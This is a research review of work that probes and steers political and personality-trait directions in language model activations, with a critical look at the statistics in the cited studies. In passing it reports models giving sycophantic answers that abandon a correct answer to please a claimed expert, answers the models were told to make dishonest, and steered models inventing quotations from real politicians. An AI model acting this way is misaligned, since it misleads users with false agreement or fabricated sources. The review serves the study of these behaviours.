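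A further test used 411 political parties from outside the United States, with left–right scores from the Manifesto Project, which codes party programmes. The correlation for Llama-2 fell to 0.531. It was above 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries. Results for single countries are noisy because most have few parties. With five parties, a random ordering reaches a correlation of 0.9 or more about 4 per cent of the time. Still, the four countries Kim and colleagues single out are all largely English-speaking, which fits the idea that the direction reflects politics as English-language texts describe it.

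### How much a name gives away

In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) tested how much of the signal comes from politicians' names. He first repeated the experiment on the 116th Congress with three models, then asked the models to reverse the characters in each politician's name instead of asking for a statement. This task involves no politics, but new probes trained on the activations still predicted DW-NOMINATE scores.

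| Best single head, rank correlation | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116th Congress, request for a statement | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| 116th Congress, name reversal | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| European Parliament, request for a statement | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

The figures for name reversal are close to the 0.75 that party alone would give. A plausible reading is that a well-known politician's name leads the model to represent the party whatever the task, and that the request for a statement adds a further 0.08 to 0.20, depending on the model. The result is also a clear case of a probe decoding information that the task does not require, since a model can reverse the letters of a name without knowing how the politician votes.

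The bottom row of the table covers 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. Their labels come from a scale that applies the NOMINATE method to votes in that parliament. Nourji obtained 0.80 to 0.87 for three Congresses of the same period, so the weaker results for the parliament are not mainly due to how long ago its members served. He suggests that English texts mention these politicians less often, that much of the writing about them is in other languages, and that the European left–right scale may not fully match the American one. The comparison is also uneven because probes for Congress can score about 0.75 from party alone, while no equally familiar label divides the European Parliament into two camps.

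### Why shared heads are not a shared direction

Nourji trained new probes for the European Parliament, so his correlations of 0.42 to 0.67 show that ideology is decodable there, but not whether the American direction transfers. To compare the two settings, he ranked all of a model's heads by how well they predicted ideology in each. The two rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 when one ranking came from the name-reversal task. He concludes that the models use a partly shared structure for politics in the two legislatures.

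The same head can predict ideology in two groups of politicians through different directions. Suppose one coordinate of a head's output tracks ideology among American politicians and another tracks it among European ones. New probes trained on each group would succeed, so the head would rank highly for both. But the American direction would be (1, 0) and the European direction (0, 1), so the American direction would order the Europeans at random. Each head in Llama-2 outputs 128 coordinates, which leaves ample room for separate directions.

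The high correlation might not be specific to politics. The American and European prompts have almost the same wording, and both end with a name and "said that". Certain heads may simply collect information about a named person at that point in the text, and would then also rank highly for predicting the person's age or profession. The name-reversal control changes the task and the wording together, so it can't rule this out. A better control would keep the wording and train probes for a non-political attribute of the same people. Nourji calls for tests with names of people outside politics and for analyses that control for party or country.

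The most direct test would be to apply the American probes to the European politicians without retraining. The closest existing result is the 0.531 for foreign parties, which indicates that a shared direction exists to some degree but predicts ideology much better for some countries than others.

### Tweets without names

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used the text of 190,491 tweets from members of Congress instead of names. Tam trained a probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict whether a tweet's author was a Republican or a Democrat. She scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one, where 0.5 is chance. The probes did little better than chance in the earliest layers, but their AUC passed 0.92 by layer 14. At layer 18, where Tam later steered the model, the AUC was 0.945, and 0.935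 on tweets the probe had not seen in training.

When Tam asked the model directly for the party, it was right only 64.4 per cent of the time. She attributes part of the gap between this accuracy and the AUC to the many tweets with no partisan content, which lower accuracy more than AUC. A rough calculation suggests that these tweets don't explain the whole gap. If a third of the tweets on each side carried no signal and the rest were perfectly clear, the AUC would be 0.944, but a good classifier would still get 83 per cent right. The model's activations therefore seem to contain considerably more information about party than its answers reflect.

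The difference of means for the same tweets had an AUC of only 0.715. Tam infers that partisanship occupies several dimensions, but a gap this large can arise even when a single direction separates the parties well. Suppose the parties differ by 2 on each of two uncorrelated coordinates, and tweets within a party vary with a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 5 on the second. The difference of means then reaches an AUC of only 0.71, while the best linear probe, which gives the noisy coordinate less weight, reaches 0.93. Subject matter could add this kind of noise, since tweets by the same party range from holiday greetings to tax bills. The difference of means may still work for steering despite its low AUC, since it often steered better than more accurate probes in the comparisons described earlier.

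The tweets show that a model's activations reflect party in running text, but not whether they reflect ideology, because the labels record only party. Tam also broke the activations down into 32,768 narrower features. Five of the ten most useful for telling the parties apart had a recognisable political theme. One of these responded to attacks on the administration over the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy policy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. A probe that relies on such features might work less well after the presidency changes parties, when the other party makes the attacks.

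The test tweets may also come from the same members as the training tweets. The collection contains hundreds of tweets per member, and Tam does not say that she kept each member's tweets together when she divided the data. If the same members appear in both parts, a probe can gain accuracy from their habits and favourite subjects. Testing on members whose tweets were not used in training would remove this advantage. A further step would be to take a direction from politicians' names and test it on the tweets.

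### From text to images

In a University of Chicago thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) used a political direction learned from text to score images. The thesis used Qwen3-VL, which accepts both text and images. The model cuts an image into patches, converts them into the same kind of vectors it uses for words, and processes both in the same layers, so Zhang could project image patches onto the direction learned from text. Zhang trained the probes on politicians' names, as Kim and colleagues had, and then asked the model to describe an image in one sentence. An image's score was the average projection over all its patches.

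This score correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.54 for 550 official portraits of members of the 116th Congress. Zhang also scored 1,367 images that members had posted on Twitter since 2017, including memes, graphics and photographs of rallies. Averaged over each member's images, the score correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.58.

The probe's training data included these politicians' names and scores. Zhang acknowledges that the model may recognise some of the faces. It could then produce activations similar to those that the name produces, and the probe would be identifying a familiar politician from a photograph. Zhang argues that even this would be informative, because it would show that the model connects a politician's face, party and ideology along one direction. That is a reasonable claim about how the model organises what it has learned about politicians, but recognising familiar faces would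 not show that the model can detect ideology in an unfamiliar face or scene.

The results could also have other explanations. Democrats in that Congress included far more women and ethnic minority members than Republicans did, so a direction that responded to gender or ethnicity would separate the parties in portraits. Many political graphics contain slogans, which the model can read as text. Researchers could address much of this by training the probes on one set of politicians, testing them on portraits of others, and comparing politicians of the same gender and party.

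Zhang next applied the direction to 25,000 general photographs from the website Unsplash. Photographs of dense cities, diverse crowds, Pride symbols and public transport tended to score as liberal, while those of open countryside, cattle, cowboys and petrol stations tended to score as conservative. The photographs have no political labels, so Zhang could not measure accuracy and presents these patterns as hypotheses. The patterns still suggest that the direction responds to more than the identity of politicians.

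The thesis also tests whether steering transfers from text to images. Janus-Pro, another model that handles both, generates a picture as a sequence of tokens, so a direction can be added at each step as usual. For the prompt "A politician", steering left gave softer facial expressions and steering right gave stiffer postures. For "Hillary Clinton", a strength of −100 produced spotlights, a surrounding crowd and a high-collared Zhongshan suit, the style associated with Mao Zedong. A strength of +100 produced darker colours and a black leather jacket.

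The thesis presents these pictures as examples, without ratings from independent viewers or a comparison with random directions of the same size. At a strength of 100, a push in almost any direction may distort a picture, and viewers who know which way the push went can easily find a political meaning in the result. The Zhongshan suit also has little to do with liberalism in Congress. If the effect is real, the direction may include associations with communism that DW-NOMINATE does not measure.

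### A comparison with truth probes

Research on truthfulness has gone further than the political studies in testing probes on deliberately different material. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than those studies used. They used five kinds of true and false statements, covering definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others but failed almost completely, with an AUC of about 0.55, on sycophantic answers, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

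The probes failed similarly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Probes trained in that setting scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance, so they tended to rank true and false statements in reverse. The labeling makes this reversal more likely, because Ying and colleagues counted a true statement as a lie when the user expected a false one.

A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on every one of them. So when a probe trained on one dataset fails on another, a general direction may still exist, because the training data may have led the probe to a narrower one. Success on several similar datasets did not guarantee success on the next. The transfer from politicians to news outlets is therefore encouraging but limited evidence that a political direction will predict ideology in other new material. These results suggest training the probe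 on names, speeches and articles together.

Ying and colleagues could also predict how well a probe would transfer to other datasets. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56 per cent of the variation in performance across datasets, while a version that accounts for how activations vary in the test data explained 98 per cent. When the activations are centred on their average, this version equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples, so rescaling the coordinates does not change it. Its success is partly to be expected, because if the target task's own probe is nearly perfect, any probe that gives similar scores must also do well. The measure is still useful for showing that two directions can have a low cosine and yet order real examples in much the same way.

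Chat training also affected transfer. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. The political tests described above mostly used chat or instruction-tuned models, so a political direction might transfer better or worse in base models.

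The sycophancy data are a demanding test because they include cases where the model's final answer differs from its first, and the two usually match. A political equivalent would attribute a liberal argument to a well-known conservative, and vice versa. The direction's prediction should then match the argument if it tracks the text's content, or the named person's politics if it tracks party reputation. None of the political reading tests described here includes such a case.

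## Whether a political direction steers classifying, voting and rewriting

A direction that predicts ideology well may not steer the model. Political directions steer most clearly when the model writes opinions, which is similar to the task used to find them. The results are much harder to interpret when the model judges someone else's statement or chooses between candidates.

### Opinions on political issues

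Kim and colleagues had Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna write essays on nine disputed issues while steering them with the probes trained on politicians' names. They used seven steering strengths from −30 to 30 and steered between 16 and 96 of the most predictive heads. This produced 1,134 essays, one for each combination of model, issue, strength and number of heads. GPT-4o rated the writer's ideology in each essay on a seven-point scale. To check these ratings, ten Americans of mixed party affiliation rated 21 of Llama-2's essays, and their average ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's (intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

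Among essays generated with at least 64 heads steered, the correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.607 in Llama-2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna, always in the intended direction. Strength accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in ratings for Llama-2 and about 15 per cent for the other two. Steering had the most reliable effect on immigration and abortion and a weaker one on free speech and trust in science. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because opinions on immigration and abortion cover a wider range to begin with.

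At a steering strength of −20, Llama-2 wrote about systemic injustices in the immigration system. At 20 it argued for admitting people on merit and warned against socialism and globalism. Some essays changed only partly. On same-sex marriage at 20, the model wrote that everyone should be able to marry the person of their choice, then that marriage is between a man and a woman. In the printed instructions to GPT-4o, a rating of 7 means strongly liberal, but in the charts high ratings mean conservative. The example essays fit the charts, so Kim and colleagues presumably reversed the scale before plotting.

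Llama-2 also generated essays from descriptions of two events that happened after its training data ended, a nuclear energy law and a 2023 strike by car workers. The strength of the push correlated with the essays' political slant at 0.479 for the law and 0.470 for the strike. With only 21 essays per event, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.75. In the published examples, the essays supported the nuclear law after a push in either direction, but for different reasons. These were the climate and marginalised communities after a push to the left, and dependence on Russia and China after a push to the right.

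The effect of steering depended heavily on the choice of layers. In Llama-2, steering heads in layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.540, while steering heads in layers 22 to 32 gave −0.022. Yet a head in layer 26 was among the ten best at predicting politicians' scores, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Accurate probes in the late layers evidently detect information that has little further effect on the slant of the text.

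The late layers also serve as a partial control, because they suggest that disturbing the model is not enough to shift the slant. A stricter control would add random directions of the same size to the same heads, as Li and colleagues did for truthfulness. Neither Kim and colleagues nor the two other political studies discussed here report such a steering test. Probes trained on shuffled scores, which Kim and colleagues had already fitted for another purpose, would be good control directions. The omission matters less for essays than for one-word answers, since a random push is unlikely to produce a coherent case for merit-based immigration but could easily favour one word over another.

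### Invented quotations

Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct along the direction that separated Republican from Democratic tweets. She shifted the residual stream at layer 18 by 15 to 30 per cent of its length. By that layer the direction had become stable, and enough layers remained for the change to affect the text. She used 150 prompts on contested issues and published completions for five.

| Prompt | Push to the left | Push to the right |
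|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | give every American health insurance | be a nightmare for taxpayers |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | benefit workers in the long term | cost the average family $1,200 a year |
| Repealing Obamacare would | be reckless | raise costs for people with existing conditions |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | a grave threat to democracy | a power grab by Trump, though 13 justices would be constitutional |
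| Bernie Sanders represents | the progressive wing of the Democrats | the radical left |

The completions on Medicare, the minimum wage and Sanders shifted in the intended direction. Both completions on Obamacare oppose repeal, and Tam describes the change as one of style rather than position. On the Supreme Court, steering left produced criticism of a mostly Democratic proposal, and steering right produced a partial defence of it. Tam describes the changes across all 150 prompts as systematic and predictable, but she reports no success rate, and only three of the five published cases clearly fit that description.

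Several completions also quote real people saying things that Tam could not trace to them. The weakest push to the right produced a quotation from the Republican congressman Mo Brooks about a tax increase of 20 to 30 per cent. A push to the left produced one from Barack Obama criticising court packing at an online fundraiser. Tam considers these invented quotations more harmful than a change of opinion, because readers are more likely to believe a claim with a named source. She argues that the direction encodes who speaks for each side as well as what each side believes.

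The published examples don't establish that steering causes the model to invent sources. Tam also tried ablation, which removes the part of each activation that lies along the direction, and one ablated completion included an invented newspaper byline with a date and time. The examples include no completions from the unmodified model, so how often it invents sources without intervention is unknown. The prompt itself may lead to quotations, because an unfinished sentence about Medicare looks like the opening of a news article. The direction may mainly affect whose name appears.

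Ablation did not reliably produce neutral text either. It produced a plain biographical description of Sanders, but also a conservative verdict on Medicare for All and a warning that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what the ablation removed.

Steering also changed answers to questions that do not mention politics. Asked where to move within the United States, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. But steering right also produced an answer about young people's need for affordable housing and a living wage, which are more often themes of the left. Tam shows only one completion per condition, and even a small change to the activations can produce a different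 completion. Repeating the completions and steering along random directions would show which of these differences are political.

### Three tasks further from the source

Zhang tested steering transfer more directly in a 2025 conference paper, which the thesis on images later extended. The source task was again predicting DW-NOMINATE scores from politicians' names. The target tasks were judging whether a statement is biased, choosing between two presidential candidates, and rewriting a statement in neutral language. Zhang steered Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B at the same seven strengths as Kim and colleagues, using the 8, 16, 32, 64 or 96 heads that best predicted the scores.

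GPT-4o-mini wrote the 240 statements for the judging and rewriting tasks, with one sentence in the name of each of 40 members of the House of Representatives on each of six topics. Three topics were domestic (abortion, the border wall, and which bathrooms transgender people may use) and three were foreign (arming Ukraine, arming Israel, and relief for civilians in Gaza). Nobody independently rated the statements' slant. The only one that Zhang prints in full is a mild call for both respect for privacy and support for all students, so some of the statements may have had little bias to detect or remove.

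The same steering strength may also produce a different push in each model, relative to the size of its activations. Zhang, like Kim and colleagues, pushes by ασθ, as described earlier, and neither paper mentions scaling the probe's coefficients θ to length 1. Suppose one model's activations are ten times as large as another's but otherwise identical. With a light ridge penalty, its coefficients will be about a tenth the size and its standard deviation ten times as large, so the push will have about the same absolute size but be about ten times weaker relative to the activations. A model that seems hard to steer may have received a smaller relative push.

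### Judging whether a statement is biased

For the judging task, Zhang asked whether a statement leaned towards a liberal or conservative viewpoint in the context of 2019 US politics. A program converted the answers to numbers between −2 and 2. Zhang averaged these over the 240 statements at each of the seven strengths, then correlated the averages with the strengths.

| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
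|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

Zhang interprets a negative correlation to mean that steering the model left makes it label more statements conservative. A diagram shows this pattern for Llama-2 with 32 steered heads, which labelled most statements conservative at a steering strength of −30 and the great majority of the same statements liberal at 30. The correlations are also mostly negative for Qwen, but mostly positive for Llama-3.1.

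Zhang explains the result in Llama-2 and Qwen as a change of viewpoint, since a moderate statement looks conservative from far enough to the left. Suppose the model and the statements are on one scale, with conservative positions above zero, and the model labels each statement by its position relative to the model's own. A model at 0 labels a statement at 0 as neutral. If steering moves the model to −1, the same statement is at +1 relative to the model, which now labels it conservative.

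The same mechanism can produce the opposite result in Llama-3.1, because steering may also change how the model represents the statement. Suppose steering moves the model to −1 and its representation of the statement to −0.4. The statement is then at +0.6 relative to the model and still looks mildly conservative. If steering instead moves the representation to −1.5, the statement is at −0.5 relative to the model and looks liberal. Zhang proposes that Llama-3.1 treats political position and perceived bias as a single dimension. Zhang's thesis adds that this happened during post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model. Neither work tests a base model, so the claim about post-training remains a conjecture.

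A preference for certain words could also explain the pattern in Llama-2 and Qwen. Conservative politicians often talk about liberals as opponents, and the probes were trained on activations from just before the model would write a politician's words. Steering the model to the right might therefore make the word "liberal" more likely after almost any statement, without changing how the model assesses the statement. Researchers could test this by having the model answer with the letters A and B and varying which letter stands for "liberal". If the effect persisted, it would point to a change of viewpoint rather than a preference for the word itself.

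### What seven averages can show

A correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, not how steep the line is. Suppose the average label rises evenly from −0.03 at a strength of −30 to 0.03 at a strength of 30. The correlation would be exactly 1, but on a scale from −2 to 2, the total change of 0.06 would be equivalent to fewer than four of the 240 statements switching from conservative to liberal.

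A large effect can give a lower correlation than a small one. If the model labelled every statement conservative at all three negative strengths and liberal at all three positive ones, with an average of 0 in between, the correlation would be 0.93. The −0.72 for Llama-2 with 64 heads could therefore reflect a weaker effect than the −0.99 with 16 heads, or a stronger one that levels off. The table doesn't show which, and Zhang reports the sizes of the shifts only in the diagram for Llama-2 with 32 heads.

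Averaging also makes Zhang's correlations look stronger than those from Kim and colleagues' essays. When Kim and colleagues steered at least 64 heads, they had 27 essays per model at each steering strength. If slant changed linearly with steering strength, averaging the slant of those essays at each strength before computing the correlation would have raised Llama-2's 0.607 to about 0.97 and Vicuna's 0.381 to about 0.91. So Zhang's higher figures are not evidence that the direction steers judgements of bias more strongly than it steers writing.

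With seven points and no underlying relationship, a correlation above 0.75 or below −0.75 would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time. Ten of Zhang's fifteen correlations pass this threshold, and all ten have the sign Zhang ascribes to the relevant model. This gives some support to the difference between the models, but the test only rules out random scatter, and almost any direction would be expected to produce a steady drift. In the two-dimensional example at the start, every direction that is not exactly at right angles to the readout changes it in proportion to the push. A random direction in a head with 128 coordinates typically has a small but nonzero cosine with the readout, about 0.09.

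Random directions could therefore also give correlations near 1 or −1, with the sign determined by chance. If so, it would not be surprising for two models to have one sign and a third the other. The large shift in Llama-2's labels is better evidence that the political direction matters, but only a comparison with random pushes of the same size would show how much of the shift is due to politics. The five results within each model are not independent confirmations, because the best 16 heads include the best 8, and so on.

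The correlation also changes sign within models, which adds to the doubt. In Llama-3.1 it goes from 0.43 with 16 heads to −0.55 with 32 and 0.94 with 64. If each head contributes its own shift and the shifts add up, the extra heads may have first cancelled the effect and then restored it. But the signs would also vary like this if the total shift with 16 and 32 heads were close to zero. With 32 heads, the only head count given in the thesis's summary of its method, the correlation is negative in all three models.

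A better report would give the average label at −20 and 20, with an interval from resampling the statements. It would also give the share of answers the program could not classify. The strengths of −30 and 30 are risky to include. Zhang dropped them from the voting task because they often produced incoherent text, but kept them for the judging task.

### A conflict over the sign

It is also unclear what a negative correlation means. Zhang states that conservative is coded as −2 and liberal as 2. In the diagram for Llama-2, a strength of −30 gives mostly conservative labels and a strength of 30 gives mostly liberal ones. Under the stated coding, the average label rises with strength, so the correlation has to be positive, but the table gives −0.97.

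The analysis most likely used the reverse of the stated coding, with conservative as 2, because the diagram names its categories in words and the main text and table caption are consistent with it. If the stated coding is correct, the caption's interpretation of the table's signs is backwards, and Llama-3.1 is the model that mostly labels more statements conservative when steered left. The thesis repeats both the coding and the table, so it does not resolve the conflict. Recomputing one correlation from the raw labels would settle it. Under either coding, Llama-3.1 mostly differs from the other two models.

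### Choosing a candidate

For the voting task, Zhang wrote 40 prompts about a choice between Joe Biden and Donald Trump and gave the model a liberal or conservative persona. Zhang steered 16, 32 or 64 heads at strengths from −20 to 20.

| Persona | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Biden throughout | Biden throughout | Biden throughout |
| Conservative, as the push moves right | more answers for Biden | more answers for Trump | little change |

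The paper and the thesis differ slightly on the conservative persona. The paper describes Qwen's results as relatively flat, while Zhang reports in the thesis that both Qwen and Llama-3.1 shifted modestly and inconsistently towards Trump. Zhang also reports no clear directional shift in Llama-2, but repeats that a push to the right made Biden more likely.

In the main text's version of the prompt, the model had to say whom a liberal would most likely vote for. "Biden" is the correct answer to that question, though Zhang regards the liberal persona's answers as resistance to steering. In the appendix's version, the answer began "As a liberal, I would vote for", which has the model speak in a role, so steering might affect it differently. The results do not distinguish between the two wordings.

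The personas may also hide a real effect of steering. A model chooses between two names by comparing their probabilities, and steering plausibly adds to the logarithm of the odds. If a neutral prompt gives even odds, steering that adds 3 to the log-odds raises the probability of "Trump" from 50 to 95 per cent. If a liberal persona starts at log-odds of −6, the same steering raises it from 0.25 to 4.7 per cent, and nearly every answer is still "Biden". The thesis offers a related explanation, that the persona may already have moved the activations so far that further steering adds little.

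Zhang could make the experiment more sensitive by dropping the persona and by reporting the probabilities of the two names instead of the chosen name, much as Debevc and colleagues did with the Political Compass. A shift from 0.25 to 4.7 per cent would then be easy to see.

A persona that merely resisted steering would produce no shift, so Llama-2's shift towards Biden when pushed to the right needs a different explanation. Zhang suggests that post-training rewards answers that human raters find agreeable, and that a strongly conservative state may trigger a correction towards Biden. The shift would also fit a preference for naming the other side, as in the judging task, or a loss of ability, if a disrupted model tends to pick the name that comes first. Comparing Zhang's prompts that name Biden first with those that name Trump first would test the last possibility.

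### Rewriting in neutral language

Zhang tested rewriting only in Llama-2, at strengths of −30, 0 and 30 with 32 steered heads. The model was instructed to remove any liberal or conservative bias from each of the 240 statements, and GPT-5 then placed each rewrite in one of five categories from left to right. The rewrites moved left at −30 and right at 30, even though the instruction stayed the same.

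For the mild statement on transgender students, the unsteered model wrote about balancing privacy with an inclusive environment. Steering left introduced "systemic oppression" and a struggle for justice. Steering right gave somewhat more weight to individual actions and preferences, and then the output became incoherent.

Zhang concludes that steering to the left gives coherent progressive text while steering to the right often damages fluency. This conclusion is based on the printed example, since Zhang gives no counts of incoherent rewrites. Kim and colleagues measured coherence and found that fewer than 40 per cent of essays were coherent at strengths beyond 30 in either direction. The rewriting task used strengths at the edge of that range, so GPT-5, the judge, may have had to assign a slant to incoherent text. Zhang accepts that human labels would be better but considers GPT-5 good enough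 for comparing the three conditions, and reports no check against human raters.

The shift in rewriting is the easiest of Zhang's results to accept because it matches the essays from the same model, but for the same reason it is weaker evidence of transfer. Rewriting produces political prose, so a direction that shifts all of the model's prose will shift the rewrites too. A more interesting possibility is that steering changes what the model treats as neutral. A model steered left would then leave liberal statements mostly unchanged and edit conservative ones heavily, whereas a general shift in prose would affect both kinds about equally. Zhang's 240 statements are suited to this comparison because each is paired with the name of a politician whose ideology is known.

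Zhang had also planned to test whether weak steering improves neutrality by helping the model notice bias. The reported strengths are too large to test this. Strengths between −10 and 10 would be more relevant to anyone who wants to use steering to reduce bias.

### One political structure or several

Zhang infers from the three tasks that models represent ideology in several partly separate structures. On this view, the direction learned from politicians' names captures political discourse, which matters for judging and rewriting statements, while votes depend on something else, such as social identity or knowledge of the candidates. The gap between questionnaire and referendum answers in the Swiss study makes this plausible, but Zhang's experiments do not establish it.

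Zhang scored the tasks differently, which is the main difficulty in comparing them. Success in judging bias meant a high correlation, which a tiny shift can produce, while success in voting meant a visible change in the average answer. Qwen's voting line could be nearly flat and still have a correlation close to 1, and its correlation of −0.99 in the judging task could come from a line that is just as flat. The claim that the direction transfers better to one task than to the other is not secure until both have an effect size on a comparable scale, such as the change in log-odds for a given amount of steering.

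If post-training taught the models fixed answers to voting questions, it would produce the same contrast without any separate structures. Developers have good reason to train chat models to answer questions about real candidates cautiously, but little reason to do so for questions about the slant of a sentence. The political direction might then influence both answers, with later layers overriding it only for votes. Running the voting task on base versions of the same models would test this. If steering to the right reliably favours Trump in the base models but not in the chat models, the resistance comes from post-training.

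The evidence for Llama-3.1 and Qwen is also incomplete, because Zhang reports no writing test for either model. Tam's results for Llama-3.1 come from a different direction, which she learned from tweets. In Llama-2, the same kind of direction as Zhang's has been shown to make essays and rewrites more liberal or more conservative. If Zhang's direction does not change the slant of Llama-3.1's writing, its odd results on the other tasks are weak evidence about how that model represents ideology.

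Finding a direction from the voting task itself would address most of these doubts. One could record activations while the model answers for voters with known preferences, train a probe or take the difference of means, and add the resulting direction at the same strength and in the same heads. If this direction also fails to change the votes, the task is hard to steer with such directions, and the failure of the direction from politicians' names is not evidence of a separate structure. If it changes the votes easily while the direction from politicians' names does not, even at equal strength, Zhang's explanation becomes much more convincing.

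## Whether trait directions relate to each other as human traits do

Pushing a model along the direction for one trait may also change other traits. In people, traits correlate in known patterns. Lonely people, for example, tend to be less satisfied with their lives. If a model's trait directions followed the same patterns, human data would help predict which other traits would change. Personality and well-being suit this question better than politics because a single group of people can fill in questionnaires on many traits.

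*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) made this comparison using the answers of 272 Taiwanese university students to seven questionnaires in Traditional Chinese. The questionnaires have 114 items and 16 subscales, which cover empathy, mood, peace of mind, the Big Five personality traits, independent and interdependent views of the self, life satisfaction and loneliness. The students' scores give a correlation for each of the 120 pairs of subscales. The study used 14 models, which were the base and instruction-tuned versions of three sizes of Llama 3 and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

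### Predicting one questionnaire from another

Hsu and colleagues gave each model one student's answers to one questionnaire and had it answer the items on the other questionnaires as that student would. They used each questionnaire in turn as the input and took the model's most probable option as its answer. They then correlated the models' answers with the students' real scores, for example predicted life satisfaction with real loneliness.

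The larger models reproduced the human pattern of correlations well but exaggerated the differences between them. In the instruction-tuned Qwen 14B, the correlations between subscales correlated with the human ones at 0.81, with a slope of 1.53, so a difference of 0.2 between two human correlations corresponded to a difference of about 0.3 in the model. The smallest instruction-tuned Qwen had a slope of only 0.52. Most models also had a small positive offset (median 0.10), so traits that are unrelated in people tended to be slightly positively correlated in the models.

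Other simulations show similar exaggeration. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave language models the Big Five answers of 816 people in China and had the models fill in nine other questionnaires. Every model had a slope above 1, and Gemini 2.5's was 1.42. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) found that simulated survey respondents overstate the link between believing misinformation and sharing it.

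Liu and colleagues attribute the steeper slopes to noise filtering. People misread items or lose concentration, which weakens the correlations between their scores, whereas models answer more consistently. Correcting for the unreliability of the human scores brought the slopes close to 1.

Slopes above 1 can also arise without measurement error. Suppose loneliness and life satisfaction correlate at −0.5 in people. Loneliness accounts for a quarter of the variation in satisfaction, and the rest depends on things like health and money. Given only a person's loneliness score, the best linear guess at their satisfaction is −0.5 times that score, with both in standard units. These guesses correlate with loneliness at −1, twice the human figure, because they leave out the variation from everything else. The effect should be weaker in the experiments, where models see many answers and must choose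 whole-number options, but it would still make a sensible predictor appear to exaggerate the human pattern.

This also weakens one of the arguments for noise filtering. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to a model's predictions, the slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12. But any extra variation unrelated to the input would lower the slope, whether that variation represented careless answers or real differences between people.

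The reliability correction removes only measurement error, so some steepness could well remain. In the study of Taiwanese students, whether any remained depends on which human scores the calculation uses.

| Human scores used | Pairs | Corrected slope, models of 7 billion parameters or more |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 subscales | 116–120 | 0.62–0.92 |
| 12 subscales with reliability of at least 0.60 | 62–66 | 0.78–1.05 |
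| 9 subscales with reliability of at least 0.70 | 36 | 0.80–1.05 |
| 5 subscales with reliability of at least 0.80 | 10 | 1.22–1.36 |
| 7 whole questionnaires | 21 | 1.19–1.39 |

Hsu and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that the exaggeration remains after correction. They discount the first row because four of the Big Five subscales have only two items each and reliabilities of 0.30 to 0.60, which makes the correction too large. However, the second and third rows also leave out those four subscales, and their slopes are still around 1 or below. Ten pairs is a small sample, and the totals for whole questionnaires are hard to interpret because one adds positive to negative mood and another mixes all five personality traits. The uncorrected slopes are clearly above 1 in the larger instruction-tuned models, but it is unclear whether the exaggeration remains after correction.

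### A direction for each subscale

To find the directions, Hsu and colleagues wrote invented profiles with answers to all 114 items. For loneliness, the "high" profiles had the highest possible answer to every loneliness item and the "low" profiles had the lowest. They filled in the other items at random, using ten different sets of random answers. With a profile in the prompt, the model responded to 20 open questions in Chinese, on subjects such as how to spend a weekend or keep up a friendship. This gave 200 high and 200 low responses per subscale. The researchers averaged the residual stream at one layer over the words of each response, then subtracted the mean of the low responses from the mean of the high ones to get each direction.

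The random backgrounds keep the human correlations out of the directions. Lonely students tend to be less satisfied, so a direction separating lonely from less lonely students would partly capture dissatisfaction. In the invented profiles, satisfaction does not vary systematically with loneliness, so any consistent overlap between the two directions must come from how the model processes the items.

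The scoring of reversed items could affect the Big Five directions. Each of these traits has one ordinary item and one reverse-scored item, for which agreement counts against the trait. If the "high" profiles have the top answer to both, they describe someone who is, for instance, both outgoing and reserved. The method description does not mention reversing answers, but the published code should show whether this was done.

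The 16 directions give 120 cosines, one for each pair of subscales. The comparison measures the correlation between these cosines and the 120 human correlations.

### The Mantel test

An ordinary significance test would treat the 120 pairs as independent observations. But each direction appears in 15 pairs, so one badly estimated direction can distort 15 cosines. The Mantel test accounts for this by shuffling the traits instead of the pairs. Here is an invented example with three traits.

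| Pair | Human correlation | Cosine | Cosine after swapping "satisfaction" and "loneliness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and good mood | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Satisfaction and loneliness | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Good mood and loneliness | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

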